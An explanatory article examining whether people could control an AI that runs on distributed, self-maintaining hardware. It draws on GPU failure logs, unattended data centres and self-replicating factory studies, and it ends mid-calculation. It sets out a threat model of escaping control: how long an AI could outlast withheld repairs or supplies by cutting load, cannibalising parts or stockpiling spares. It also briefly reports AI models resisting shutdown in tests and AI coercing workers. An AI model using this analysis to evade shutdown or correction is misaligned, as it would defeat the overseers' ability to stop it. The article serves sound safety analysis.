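# Could humans control AI that maintains its own distributed hardware?

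## What controlling a machine through its hardware means

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software, so it needs a physical machine to run. Current AI runs on computers filled with specialised chips. These computers use electricity and give off heat, and their parts wear out and are replaced with parts from factories where people work. Anyone who controls the building, the power line or the stock of spare parts therefore has some control over the AI, however the software behaves. How strong that control is, and how much of it would remain if an AI ran in many places and maintained its own machines, are questions for both engineering and AI safety, the study of how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it.

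### What happens physically when a model runs

Most leading AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculating units with connections of varying strength between them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts those strengths whenever the network makes a mistake on an example. Each strength is a number called a weight. RAND, an American research organisation, uses "weights" for everything a model has learned in training. The finished model is in practice a file of these numbers, and anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run it.

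The files are large, though not enormous by the standards of modern storage. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026), a review of AI chips, puts GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, at 350 gigabytes, or two bytes per weight. A small model with 8 billion weights takes 16 gigabytes. DeepSeek R1, a large Chinese model, takes 670 gigabytes according to *BOOST* (2026), a paper on moving data faster inside AI chips. Engineers can shrink the files by storing each weight less precisely. Patel and Singh describe a method that uses three or four bits per weight instead of sixteen and loses little accuracy, which would bring GPT-3 below 90 gigabytes. The size of the file limits which machines can run the model.

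The arithmetic happens on accelerators, chips built for the calculations that AI models need, the best known of which are graphics processing units (GPUs). When a user sends a request, the accelerator first processes the whole text in one parallel pass. It then produces the answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, running the full model again for each new token. Each run requires fetching the weights from memory next to the processor. Servers handle many requests together so that the requests share each fetch, which *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares to a single warehouse trip that fills many orders. Fetching data takes far more energy than calculating with it. Patel and Singh give 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for one access to memory outside the processor, against a few picojoules for one calculation inside it.

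The largest models do not fit in the memory of one accelerator, so operators link many of them in a data centre, a building that supplies the chips with power, cooling and network connections. AI developers are now waiting for both electricity and memory. Patel and Singh cite a projection by the International Energy Agency that the world's data centres will use around 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, roughly double the 485 of 2025. They also report that the fast memory accelerators need has been in short supply since 2025. The agency expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

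Cutting the power to an AI's hardware stops the computation and erases the copy of the weights in the accelerator's working memory, but the copy on a storage drive survives. Anyone who still has that file can start the model again on other hardware.

### Physical correctability and corrigibility

Physical correctability is how easily people can stop, repair or alter a machine by acting on its hardware and supplies. It comes in degrees and depends on separate powers, and people may have some without the others.

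People can stop a machine by cutting its power or disconnecting it. This works at once, but somebody has to reach the machine or the line that feeds it. People can also repair or alter the machine, for example by replacing a faulty part or loading different weights onto its storage. That takes closer access and some knowledge of what is wrong. From a distance, people can withhold what the machine needs by not delivering fuel, spare parts or new chips, but this works only as fast as the machine's stocks run down and its parts wear out. Withholding works only through physical dependence, an AI's need for things that people provide.

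A satellite's operators have some of these powers over it but not others. Its solar panels supply its electricity, so nobody on the ground can unplug it, and nobody can visit most satellites to replace a part. The operators can shut it down by radio, but only if the satellite's own computer carries out the command.

That last condition concerns corrigibility, a system's disposition to accept correction or shutdown. Corrigibility describes how the system behaves, while physical correctability depends on its situation. A model could accept every correction yet run on hardware that nobody can reach, or resist every correction while running on a single server with an accessible power switch. The distinction matters in practice because researchers have already run tests in which AI models resisted shutdown, as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) notes.

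Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, draws a similar distinction between capability control, which limits what a system can do through measures such as confinement and shut-off mechanisms, and motivational control, which aims to build a system that does not seek to do harm. Physical correctability is close to capability control but also includes the supply chain behind the machine. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that capability control is at best a temporary measure against a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more able than any person. He himself argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI by any method.

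Authors use the phrase "loss of control" in more than one sense. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses it for cases where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Gruetzemacher uses a stricter definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. A model that ignores its instructions on a server with a working off switch meets only the looser definition. Physical correctability matters mainly for the stricter one, because it is one way people might regain control.

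### Distributed is not the same as self-maintaining

Two properties could weaken people's physical control over an AI. They are easily confused, but a system can have either one without the other. A system is distributed if it runs in several places, so that stopping it in one place does not stop it in the others. It is self-maintaining if it can detect and repair its own faults without human labour, even if people made the parts it uses.

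| | People do the upkeep | The machines do their own upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| **Runs in one place** | A single server in an office | A sealed, unattended facility that replaces failed parts from a store inside |
| **Distributed** | A botnet: many infected computers under one hidden operator | A self-sufficient machine economy: mines, factories, power stations and robots that run without people |

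A single server is easy to control because its owner can switch it off, open it up or decline to repair it. A botnet is harder to control because it has no single switch, and its operator can lose many machines and carry on. But the botnet still depends on the owners of the infected computers to maintain its hardware. They pay for the electricity and replace broken drives, usually without knowing what else their machines are doing.

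With the sealed facility the position is roughly reversed. Refusing to send technicians has no effect until the spare parts run out, but the whole system stands at one address with a power cable running into it. (If it generates its own power, people have to go to the building.)

The machine economy combines both properties and is also self-sufficient. A self-sufficient system could keep itself running and growing without human labour, as the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra explains in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, whereas a system that only maintains itself may still rely on human factories for its parts. A wide range of systems falls between the sealed facility and the machine economy, doing some of their own upkeep and depending on people for the rest.

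### From Butler's attendants to Turing's switch

The idea that machines depend on people is much older than the computer. In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler. Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life, developing far faster than plants or animals, and expected them to become the superior race. He wrote that people would still have to feed them, treat them when sick, help at the birth of new ones and turn the dead ones into new machines. In his view, machines were "entirely dependent upon man" until they could reproduce by themselves.

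Butler inferred that the machines would treat people well, much as farmers look after their livestock, and he thought each side depended on the other. But he did not conclude that people would stay in charge. His letter ends with a call to destroy every machine. He added that if this was already impossible, the harm was done and people had made something they could no longer get rid of.

Later writers imagined machines that didn't need attendants. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, traces this change through Butler's own novel *Erewhon* (1872), which pointed out that machines were already making most machines. No single machine had to copy itself if a society of machines could reproduce collectively. In 1879 the novelist George Eliot imagined machines capable of "self-supply, self-repair, and reproduction", which comes close to the modern idea of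 self-sufficiency. The history's closing chapter, *The Next Evolution*, notes that nobody has yet built the large self-reproducing machines these writers imagined.

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, briefly mentioned the off switch in a BBC radio talk of May 1951, "Can Digital Computers Think?". He said that machines might come to think better than people, and that even if people could keep them subservient, perhaps "by turning off the power at strategic moments", the human species would feel humbled. In another talk from about the same year, he cited *Erewhon* and said that one should expect machines to take control at some stage. He also said there that "there would be no question of the machines dying". The reasoning that follows assumes the opposite, that machines do die unless somebody looks after them.

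### The dependence argument

Butler's attendants and Turing's switch both appear in a line of reasoning that one can call the dependence argument. It holds that AI stays controllable because people maintain and supply its hardware. Spelled out, it has five premises:

1. An AI needs working hardware.
2. Hardware fails without maintenance and supplies.
3. Only people can provide these.
4. People can withdraw them, or switch the hardware off, wherever it runs.
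5. People would notice in time and act together.

Under premises 1 to 3, an AI needs people, but this need gives people control only if premises 4 and 5 also hold. Switching a machine off works even if its hardware never breaks and robots look after it, so control by shutdown requires only premises 1, 4 and 5. If a system became fully self-maintaining, people could no longer control it by withholding repairs, but anyone who could still reach the switch could turn it off. The failure of a premise would not prove that AI was beyond control, since a corrigible system might accept correction anyway.

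*Premise 1*, read strictly, fails only if a model could act with no machine running it. It is easier to imagine a looser kind of failure, in which a capable model needs so little hardware, and of such a common sort, that it could always find some. Taking hardware away would then do almost nothing to control it. The difference between a 16-gigabyte model file and a 670-gigabyte one gives some sense of how much the hardware requirement can vary.

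*Premise 2* would fail, for practical purposes, if unattended hardware kept working for longer than any struggle over control was likely to last. Electricity is one of the supplies, so the machines would also need a power source that ran that long without deliveries or repair.

Premise 3 would be false only if machines could do the work of the technicians and of the miners, builders and chip makers behind them. It could fail in stages, since robots might replace broken parts long before they could manufacture new ones. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure on which an advanced AI would depend: data centres, networks, robots, production, and power generation and distribution. He says an AI would need all five to function worldwide, but some of them could be enough for it to survive locally or regionally. The premise might therefore hold for a global system but fail for a smaller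 one.

Premise 4 depends mainly on the words "wherever it runs". It fails if some of the hardware is out of reach, whether because nobody knows where it is, its owner wants it to keep running or another government protects it. People have to find every additional copy, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers cannot recall a model's weights once they have published them. Gruetzemacher says that emergency plans to shut down data centres and networks assume that the AI relies on infrastructure the authorities can access and control, and that somebody has to check this assumption if the AI is working against them. People might also be able to cut the supplies but not dare to, because hospitals and waterworks use the same electricity.

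Premise 5 is about people more than machines. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that this requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and that each part can fail. Sensing fails if warning signs arrive so late or distorted that operators see nothing wrong. The people in charge may see the signs but be unable to decide what to do. An intervention can come at the wrong time or place, as when one country shuts its data centres while its neighbours leave theirs running. Gruetzemacher adds that some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions. He also describes a slower route to losing control, in which a society relies on AI for so long that it loses the skills to do without it and can no longer agree to switch it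 off.

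## How computer hardware fails and how long it runs unattended

Premise 2 of the dependence argument, that hardware fails without maintenance and supplies, is plainly true over decades. How soon the failures come is less clear. A well-cooled accelerator can run for years without anyone touching it, but the building around it needs electricity, cooling and a network, and can stop working much sooner.

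### What breaks and how people repair it

A faulty accelerator can often be recovered without being replaced. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of one AI cluster by the South Korean software company Lablup, sorts error codes by the fix they need. Some faults clear when software restarts the program that was running. Others require resetting the accelerator, or rebooting the whole server if the accelerator has dropped off the server's internal connections. Restarting the program works more often in some clusters than in others. According to *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering quickly from faults, restarting resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, but 73% in a study of 256 GPUs.

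The memory beside a GPU's processor corrects single wrong bits automatically. If two bits go wrong together, the GPU can replace the faulty row of memory with a spare, but once the spares run out it reports a failure. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes how this worked on Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with 1,168 GPUs. Delta's engineers replace GPUs that repeatedly report this failure. They also have to notice errors, and one memory error on Delta persisted for 17 days because no monitoring prompted a reset.

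Optical links carry data between servers as light, through plug-in devices called transceivers. These fail more often than copper cables, according to *SHIFT* (2025), a paper on network faults. It also cites the Chinese company Alibaba, which attributed 15.8% of its training failures to the network (9.1% to network cards and 6.7% to optics). The repair is often simple but must be done by hand. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, note that technicians commonly unplug a transceiver and plug it back in, or clean dust off a fibre.

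Fans and pumps wear out because they have moving parts, and backup batteries lose capacity as they age. Technicians usually replace these parts whole, as they do power supplies and storage drives. A failed server fan affects one machine, while a failed pump in the building's cooling system may affect hundreds.

### Fault logs from large training runs

Training is the hardest test of reliability, because thousands of accelerators work in step and one fault can halt them all. Operators regularly save the state of the model so they can restart from the last copy. Their logs count interruptions to the job, and that count can differ from the number of broken chips.

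The best-known log comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 405B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and attributes 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. It gives the 148 faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the total, but 148 of 419 is 35%. Three newer logs can be compared with it. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about twice as many GPUs. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers every training job on that company's platform over three months. The third log, from Lablup, covers a much smaller cluster of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs.

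| Log | Size | Period or rate | Events | Most frequent entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 GPUs | 54 days | 419 interruptions | Faulty GPUs 148; GPU memory 72; software bugs 54 |
| Wan and colleagues | 778,135 jobs of all sizes | Three months | About 55,400 incidents | Errors in GPU programs 19,968; deliberate changes to code or data 9,582; overloaded processors 6,095 |
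| Salpekar and colleagues | About 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 678 interruptions | GPU memory 155; devices on the server's internal connections 122; communication timeouts 61 |
| Lablup | 504 GPUs | 55 days | 17 failures | Links between GPUs 5; slow running and similar 5; GPU memory 2 |

Meta seems to have become better at keeping its machines running. Assuming eight GPUs per server, the Llama 3 run had 3.8 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, against 2.3 in the later job. Faults in the GPU's calculating parts used to be the leading cause, but Salpekar and colleagues put them at 7.4%, after Meta worked on specific faults and removed malfunctioning GPUs more quickly. Memory then became the largest cause. On Delta, Cui and colleagues found GPU memory over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU hardware, measured by the time between errors. The two systems have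 different chips and workloads, so it would be unwise to call any one part the weak point of all AI hardware.

ByteDance's very large total is limited evidence of how often hardware fails. Only 311 of the incidents, well under 1%, were clearly logged as bad GPU memory, unavailable GPUs or bad disks. Others may also have had hardware causes, but the cause often can't be determined from the symptom. In one month of large jobs, Wan and colleagues investigated 62 cases where a program had tried to use memory it should not have touched, and traced 41 to the users' own code and 21 to the infrastructure.

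Faults are hardest to find when a chip gives wrong answers without reporting an error. Meta engineers traced 37 interruptions of this general kind to seven servers, in investigations that took from several hours to several days. ByteDance needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the GPUs behind one such problem. Finding these faults is mostly mental work, though, so a capable AI might be able to do it itself.

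Software already handles most interruptions. During the Llama 3 run, Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times in 54 days. ByteDance kept a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs productive up to 97% of the time. But the software usually replaces a faulty server with a healthy one rather than repairing it, so without repairs the stock of healthy servers shrinks. Lablup's cluster had 60 servers for training and three spares, and it had 17 failures in 55 days. If every failure had permanently disabled a server, the spares would have lasted about ten days, but many of the faults needed only a reset or reboot.

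Larger clusters also fail more often because they have more parts. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, gives the example of 100,000 GPUs whose network links each last five years on average. Among that many links, the first failure would come after about 26 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes at that scale. With ordinary methods, each failure would stop training for ten minutes, leaving only 44% of the time for useful work. Salpekar and colleagues raised this to 80% by dividing the job among several groups of GPUs, each holding a full copy of the model. When one group fails, the others continue, and the failed group later fetches the current state from them.

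Frequent interruptions therefore hinder training a new model more than running an existing one. Separate servers can run separate copies of a finished model, so a fault in one need not stop the rest.

### How long accelerators would last without repairs

If working accelerators fail at a constant rate and nobody replaces them, the number still working after a time *t* is

N(t) = N0·exp(−λt)

where N0 is the number at the start and λ is the failure rate. The number falls quickly at first and then more slowly, because fewer accelerators are left to fail.

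A commonly cited failure rate for datacenter GPUs is 9% a year. *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, by the technology journalist Shilov, extrapolates this rate from the Llama 3 log, which recorded 148 faulty GPUs and 72 memory failures in 54 days. Those 220 failures amount to 1.34% of the 16,384 GPUs, or about 9% over a full year. At that rate, the fraction still working after five years without repairs would be exp(−0.09 × 5), or 0.64. Around 64,000 of 100,000 accelerators would still work, and half would have failed after 7.7 years.

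The 9% figure comes from interruptions, and some of those GPUs probably worked again after a reset, so the true rate of permanent failure could be lower. The rate could also rise with age, as Shilov expects, in which case a constant λ underestimates failures in the later years.

Other records give very different rates. Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020), in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, analysed more than 100,000 GPU-years on an American supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs and found that reliability depended on how well the GPUs shed heat. The software engineer Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, reads from the study's chart that over 95% of the GPUs in the best-cooled position survived three years, which implies a failure rate of at most 1.7% a year. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on keeping AI services running through faults, cites much higher hardware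 failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM, where many failures needed repair by the vendor. The table shows what each rate would mean if nobody repaired anything.

| Source of the rate | λ per year | Working after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan's best-cooled GPUs | 0.017 | 98% | 92% | 84% |
| Llama 3 interruptions | 0.09 | 91% | 64% | 41% |
| IBM, 2% a month | 0.24 | 79% | 30% | 9% |
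| IBM, 5% a month | 0.60 | 55% | 5% | 0.2% |

None of these machines ran unattended. Titan's operators had to do three rounds of rework on its GPU assemblies and circuit boards, so even the best figure comes from a machine that people had partly rebuilt. Its GPUs also drew less power than current ones.

Published estimates of a GPU's lifetime differ just as much. Shilov quotes an unnamed Google architect who expected GPUs to last one to three years under heavy use, but he could not verify the source. Goedecke traces the quotation to what looks like a paid interview for investors. He contrasts it with Google's claim that some of its own AI chips had run at full load for eight years, and with a February 2026 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that it had never retired a server with A100s, a GPU model introduced in 2020. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI,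 puts GPU lifetimes at about five to seven years. Low estimates sometimes come from confusing physical life with economic life. According to an analysis in Fortune (2026), AI hardware loses its value in about three years, while the large cloud companies spread its cost over five or six. An owner may scrap a working chip because a newer one earns more per unit of electricity, but an AI trying to keep running would have no such reason to give it up.

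The AI would also need very few of the chips. The 670-gigabyte file of DeepSeek R1 fits easily in one of the servers that Lablup describes, which has eight GPUs with 192 gigabytes of memory each. At a failure rate of 9% a year, the chance that all eight still work after five years is exp(−0.09 × 8 × 5), or just under 3%. A site with 100,000 GPUs has 12,500 such servers, so about 340 would still have all eight working. The real number would be smaller because other parts would have failed by then, though an AI that could move parts between servers might keep more of them running. If power and cooling continued, refusing to repair the chips would take many years to stop such a model.

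### Why the building stops before the chips

Accelerators fail one at a time, and the rest can keep running. But every chip in the building needs power and cooling, and a job spread over many servers also needs the network. If one of these shared systems fails, the jobs that depend on it stop, even if every chip is in good condition.

Cui and colleagues count eight system-wide outages on Delta in 855 days. Three came from the network, two from the file system, two from maintenance, and one from a tornado that disturbed the power supply. None came from GPU errors. Leaving out maintenance, there was an outage every 142 days on average. If any such outage would have stopped the system permanently because nobody was there to restart it, the survival formula gives it about an 8% chance of lasting a year. This estimate is crude because an automatic restart might have fixed some of the outages,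 but Delta also had staff looking after it between outages, which an unattended system would not.

How long hardware runs unattended depends heavily on who leaves. If only the technicians leave, the power company continues to supply the building and the hardware runs down slowly. If the people who provide its supplies leave too, the electricity grid becomes the first concern. AI Impacts points out that people run the power plants and that many parts of the grid can break and need replacing, but it doesn't estimate how long the grid would last without people. AI training also strains the grid. Meta reported that when tens of thousands of GPUs paused or resumed together, the data centre's power draw changed by tens of megawatts.

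When the grid fails, a data centre typically runs on batteries for a short time and then on generators for as long as the fuel lasts. Teague and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 H100 GPUs draws around 150 megawatts, or 3,600 megawatt-hours a day. A diesel generator produces roughly 4 kilowatt-hours per litre, so the site would burn about 900,000 litres a day at full load. An AI that controlled the site could cut the load to 1% by switching off all but about 1,000 GPUs. That much fuel would then in principle last more than three months, although large generators run inefficiently at such low output.

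Cooling stops when the electricity does, and it can also fail if a pump or chiller breaks. Teague and colleagues note that ventilation and cooling equipment has historically used 25% to 40% of the electricity in air-cooled data centres on land. Chips slow down when they get too hot, to prevent damage. Even in normal operation, Meta saw training speed vary by 1% to 2% with the time of day because of this. Without any cooling, a fully loaded building would have to shut down. Running fewer chips would ease this problem too.

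A network failure does less harm to an AI that can run on a single server. The failure cuts the site off from the outside world or splits it into parts, but each server can go on computing. Engineers are making networks inside data centres less dependent on prompt repair. In tests reported in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026), a faulty transceiver briefly interrupted four links, and training slowed by about 25% for a minute before recovering. The operators gave very low priority to repairing links that repeatedly dropped out. Some single points of failure remained, such as the transceiver that serves all the ports of a server's network card.

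So premise 2 is much stronger for supplies than for maintenance. People who control a large site's electricity can stop it quickly, but withholding repairs alone may take years to work. A small part of the site with its own power source could last much longer than the full site.

### Hardware that nobody can reach

A few operators have run computers where technicians couldn't reach them. The best-documented case is Microsoft's Project Natick experiment. In June 2018 the company lowered a sealed steel cylinder containing 864 servers to the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, and left it there until July 2020. Teague and colleagues report that less than 1% of the servers failed, about one eighth of the rate in comparable facilities on land. At that rate, more than 97% would still have worked after five years.

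Microsoft credited the result to the cylinder's dry nitrogen, which lacked the oxygen and moisture that corrode equipment, and to the absence of people inside who could bump into servers, pull on cables or make mistakes during maintenance. This counts against a simple version of premise 2, because human upkeep prevents some failures but also causes others.

Natick was still far from independent. A cable from the shore supplied its electricity and data, so people could have turned it off without raising it. Its servers had no GPUs, and the whole cylinder drew 240 kilowatts. When a server failed, software moved its work elsewhere and the broken machine stayed where it was. Microsoft ended the project in 2024, and Teague and colleagues say many observers blamed the difficulty of servicing and upgrading sealed hardware. They expect a large underwater training run to be much harder than Natick,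 because nitrogen does not prevent optical faults and nobody could reach the transceivers. The operator would need either difficult repairs at sea or a lot of spare equipment.

The Chinese company Highlander now runs such facilities commercially. It has two modules of about 400 servers each off Hainan, and in May 2026 it opened a partly submerged site near Shanghai that was drawing 2.3 megawatts. An offshore wind farm supplies over 95% of the Shanghai site's electricity, and the grid supplies the rest. A site with its own wind power depends less on the grid, but the turbines and the submarine cable also need upkeep.

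Hardware in orbit is harder still to replace. *GPU Useful Life*, an anonymous and therefore weak compilation of industry figures, cites an estimate of three to six months to test equipment on the ground, launch it and put it into service. It notes that operators can swap individual GPUs on Earth but cannot upgrade a system in orbit partway through its life. They could launch extra hardware at the start instead. At a failure rate of 9% a year, they would have to launch about 1,570 accelerators to have 1,000 working after five years. The rate in orbit could be quite different, since the Titan and Llama 3 hardware was not exposed to radiation in space or cooled in a vacuum.

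People keep only partial physical control over computers in a sealed cylinder powered from the shore. They can't easily alter the hardware, but they can cut its power, which they can't do with a solar-powered satellite.

### Repair in machines and in living things

A cut closes because nearby cells divide and make new tissue, using material from food, but a chip cannot grow a new transistor when one burns out. Chips "self-repair" mostly by switching to spares that the manufacturer built in, as with Delta's spare memory rows. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) describes the same approach for optical links, in which arrays of tiny lasers include extra ones to take over from those that fail. When the spares run out, the part needs replacing.

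Broken parts are easier to replace in electronics than in living bodies. A technician can swap a broken GPU for an identical one without matching tissue or waiting for anything to heal. Because many parts are standard, technicians can also repair one broken server with parts from another. At present this mostly benefits people, because they hold most of the parts and can fit them. If robots could fit the parts, an AI would benefit in the same way until its stock ran out.

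Software is even easier to restore. A server that loses an AI's weights can reload them from a copy, whereas a person who loses a brain function may never fully recover it. This helps people correct an AI, since they can return to an earlier version if a change goes wrong. It also helps the AI, because a stored copy survives a power cut.

Even the largest stock of spare accelerators eventually runs out, whereas a body can keep making new cells from food. Once the spares are gone, every failed chip is a permanent loss unless a factory makes another one.

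## What an AI would have to produce to do without people

A factory that makes accelerators needs machines, chemicals and electricity from suppliers that have suppliers of their own. People work at nearly every stage, so premise 3 of the dependence argument, that only people can maintain and supply the hardware, holds today. To make the premise false, an AI might have to replace only a few servers, or all the equipment used to make and run them, including furnaces and power lines.

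### Self-sufficiency and weaker milestones

Cotra's post *Self-sufficient AI* (5 January 2026) sets the most demanding standard. She describes a "completely self-sufficient AI population", meaning a set of AI systems together with the chips, factories, power supply and robots behind them. The population is self-sufficient if the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

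To do without people, AIs would have to do much more than repair their hardware. Cotra supposes that they might at first add copies by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once no more would fit, they would need more hardware. They would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch them into chips, and construct buildings and power stations. Over longer periods they would have to find new materials and energy sources as the old ones ran short, and cope with pollution from their own industry. They might also need protection from geomagnetic storms, disturbances caused by the Sun that can damage power grids.

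The definition covers what AIs are actually running as well as what they are capable of. Suppose an AI could operate every machine in a power station, but people had never handed the stations over. If those people died, the AI might not manage to build and deploy enough robots before the grid failed. Cotra regards this as a strength of her definition, because she expects companies to automate quickly once AI can do the work. (She thinks self-sufficiency more likely than not within ten years.)

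An AI could fall well short of this and still need far fewer people than it does now. In Asterisk, Cotra suggests asking whether an AI population needs a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. She thinks the difference matters a great deal, because an AI could coerce a few thousand workers, or that many could choose to help it. The workers' skills matter too. She imagines unskilled workers wearing cameras and earpieces and following an AI's instructions, which would remove the need for trained chip engineers but not for human labor.

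Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, accepts in the same conversation that this could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace people entirely. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of workers, whereas Cotra pictures millions of robots with a few thousand people filling the gaps. Lee replies that the gaps are all over the world, so people would have to be on site in places like Chilean mines, telephone poles and the crawl spaces where cables run. He expects machines to do 95% to 99% of the work in many jobs, with a person on site doing the rest.

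The percentages understate Lee's point. If 50,000 sites each need one person for 1% of the working day, the total labour equals 500 full-time jobs, but 500 people could do it only if they could travel between the sites quickly enough. Robots that could be sent anywhere and do almost anything would remove the problem, but nobody has such robots yet.

### Parts, materials, energy and information

Engineers asked what a machine needs to reproduce itself long before anyone asked this about AI. In lectures in 1948 and 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann described a machine that builds a copy of itself from a "sea" of spare parts. The machine reads from a tape which part to look for, then picks one up and tests it. If the part is wrong, the machine throws it back. Otherwise, it joins the part to those it already has. Once the new machine is complete, the old one copies its tape into it and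 switches it on.

The machine uses the tape twice, first as instructions to follow and then as data to copy, so the tape does not need to contain a description of itself, which would lead to an endless regress. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, note that von Neumann left the energy supply for later. He died in 1957 before finishing the design, and nobody built the machine.

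Von Neumann's machine was also supplied with its parts, and they were fairly advanced. A machine can replicate very easily if its supplies are advanced enough. In one example from a NASA study, a robot arm works between two conveyor belts, one carrying arms that are complete except for a fuse and the other carrying fuses. The arm "replicates" by putting a fuse into an unfinished arm. Freitas and Merkle conclude that it is meaningless to call a machine self-replicating without naming its inputs. Robots that assembled AI servers from delivered chips would be replicating in roughly this sense, and would have to stop if the deliveries stopped.

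A ten-week NASA summer project in 1980 produced a rough design for a factory on the Moon that could build more factories. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a 100-tonne "seed" that would land, unpack itself over a year and then make its own mass in new machinery every year. Robots would dig up lunar soil, and the factory would extract chemical elements from it, turn them into parts and assemble the parts. A roof of solar cells would supply about 1.7 megawatts of power.

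The central problem of the design was closure, the share of its needs that a production system can supply for itself. A system can be closed in some respects but not others.

| Closure of | What the system must be able to do | How an AI's hardware could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Make every component of its own machines | Robots build servers but cannot make the chips |
| Materials | Obtain and process every substance in those components | A chip plant runs out of a purified gas |
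| Energy | Generate enough power, in the right form | A site has solar panels but cannot make new ones |
| Information | Direct and control every process | A machine needs settings that only its operators know |

A factory with full closure would still take in sunlight and ore, but it would gather them without human help. Freitas and Gilbreath also ask whether a factory can make enough of each part, and make it fast enough. If 9% of a group's 1,000 accelerators fail each year, the group needs about 90 replacements a year. It would shrink if its plant could make every component but finished only 50 accelerators a year.

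Closure seems possible in principle, because the factories of a large industrial country can together make everything that is in them. They, or factories like them, have done so before. Freitas and Merkle give a smaller example, Henry Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which took in ore, coal and rubber from Ford's own mines and plantations and turned out finished cars. The complex made nearly every part of a car, but closure would require making every part of the car factory.

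Both examples also had people in them. Freitas and Merkle call an economy self-replicating if it produces all of its own structure, whether people or computers control it. That definition is reasonable for an engineer, but it doesn't cover the subject of premise 3, because an economy can supply all of its own parts, materials and energy and still depend on people for every decision and repair.

### How many copies a nearly closed factory can make

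Suppose a factory of mass *m* can make a share *c* of its own mass and has to import the rest. Each copy then needs imports of *m*(1−*c*). If the total mass of imports available is *I*, the number of copies *N* is limited to

N ≤ I / (m(1−c))

A 100-tonne factory with 96% closure needs 4 tonnes (100 × 0.04) from outside for every copy. With 40 tonnes in store, it can make at most ten copies. The table shows how this changes with closure.

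| Closure by mass | Imports per 100-tonne copy | Copies from a 40-tonne store |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 4 |
| 96% | 4 tonnes | 10 |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 40 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 tonnes | 400 |
| 100% | None | No limit from imports |

The 96% comes from earlier studies of manufacturing in space, which estimated 90% to 96% closure for factories that were not meant to copy themselves. According to Freitas and Merkle, the NASA team's goal for its lunar factory, a paper design, was 100% closure of materials, parts and energy, but not necessarily of information, since people on Earth might control the factory by radio. Freitas and Zachary (1981), describing the same project, call its figures crude estimates intended as a proof of principle.

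The total imports needed rise as the factories multiply. If every factory builds one copy a year, the NASA schedule gives 512 factories after ten working years. At 96% closure, the 511 copies would need 2,044 tonnes of imports, half of it in the final year. Stopping the deliveries would stop the growth once the stores were empty. Existing factories could keep running until they ran out of a part they could not replace.

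Total mass can be a misleading measure, because one missing item can hold up everything else. Suppose each copy of a factory needs 3.9 tonnes of imported bearings and 0.1 tonnes of imported chips. A stockpile of 390 tonnes of bearings and one tonne of chips has enough bearings for 100 copies but enough chips for only ten. Whichever import runs out first sets the limit, so a factory could make 99.9% of its own parts by mass and still depend completely on a small box of imported ones.

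An AI that only had to keep its present hardware going would need replacement chips, not copies of whole factories. At 90 failures a year, a store of 900 accelerators would keep 1,000 running for about ten years, assuming the spares did not deteriorate on the shelf and the power stayed on. Even if the AI could make none of its own chips, refusing to supply it with new ones would have no effect for about a decade.

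### Why the last few per cent are the hardest

The lunar study includes a calculation that shows where the difficulty comes from. For each chemical element, Freitas and Gilbreath work out how much soil the factory has to process to make one kilogram of machinery. If *O* is the element's share of the machinery, *I* its share of the soil and *E* the fraction that the process recovers, the amount of soil is

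R = O / (E × I)

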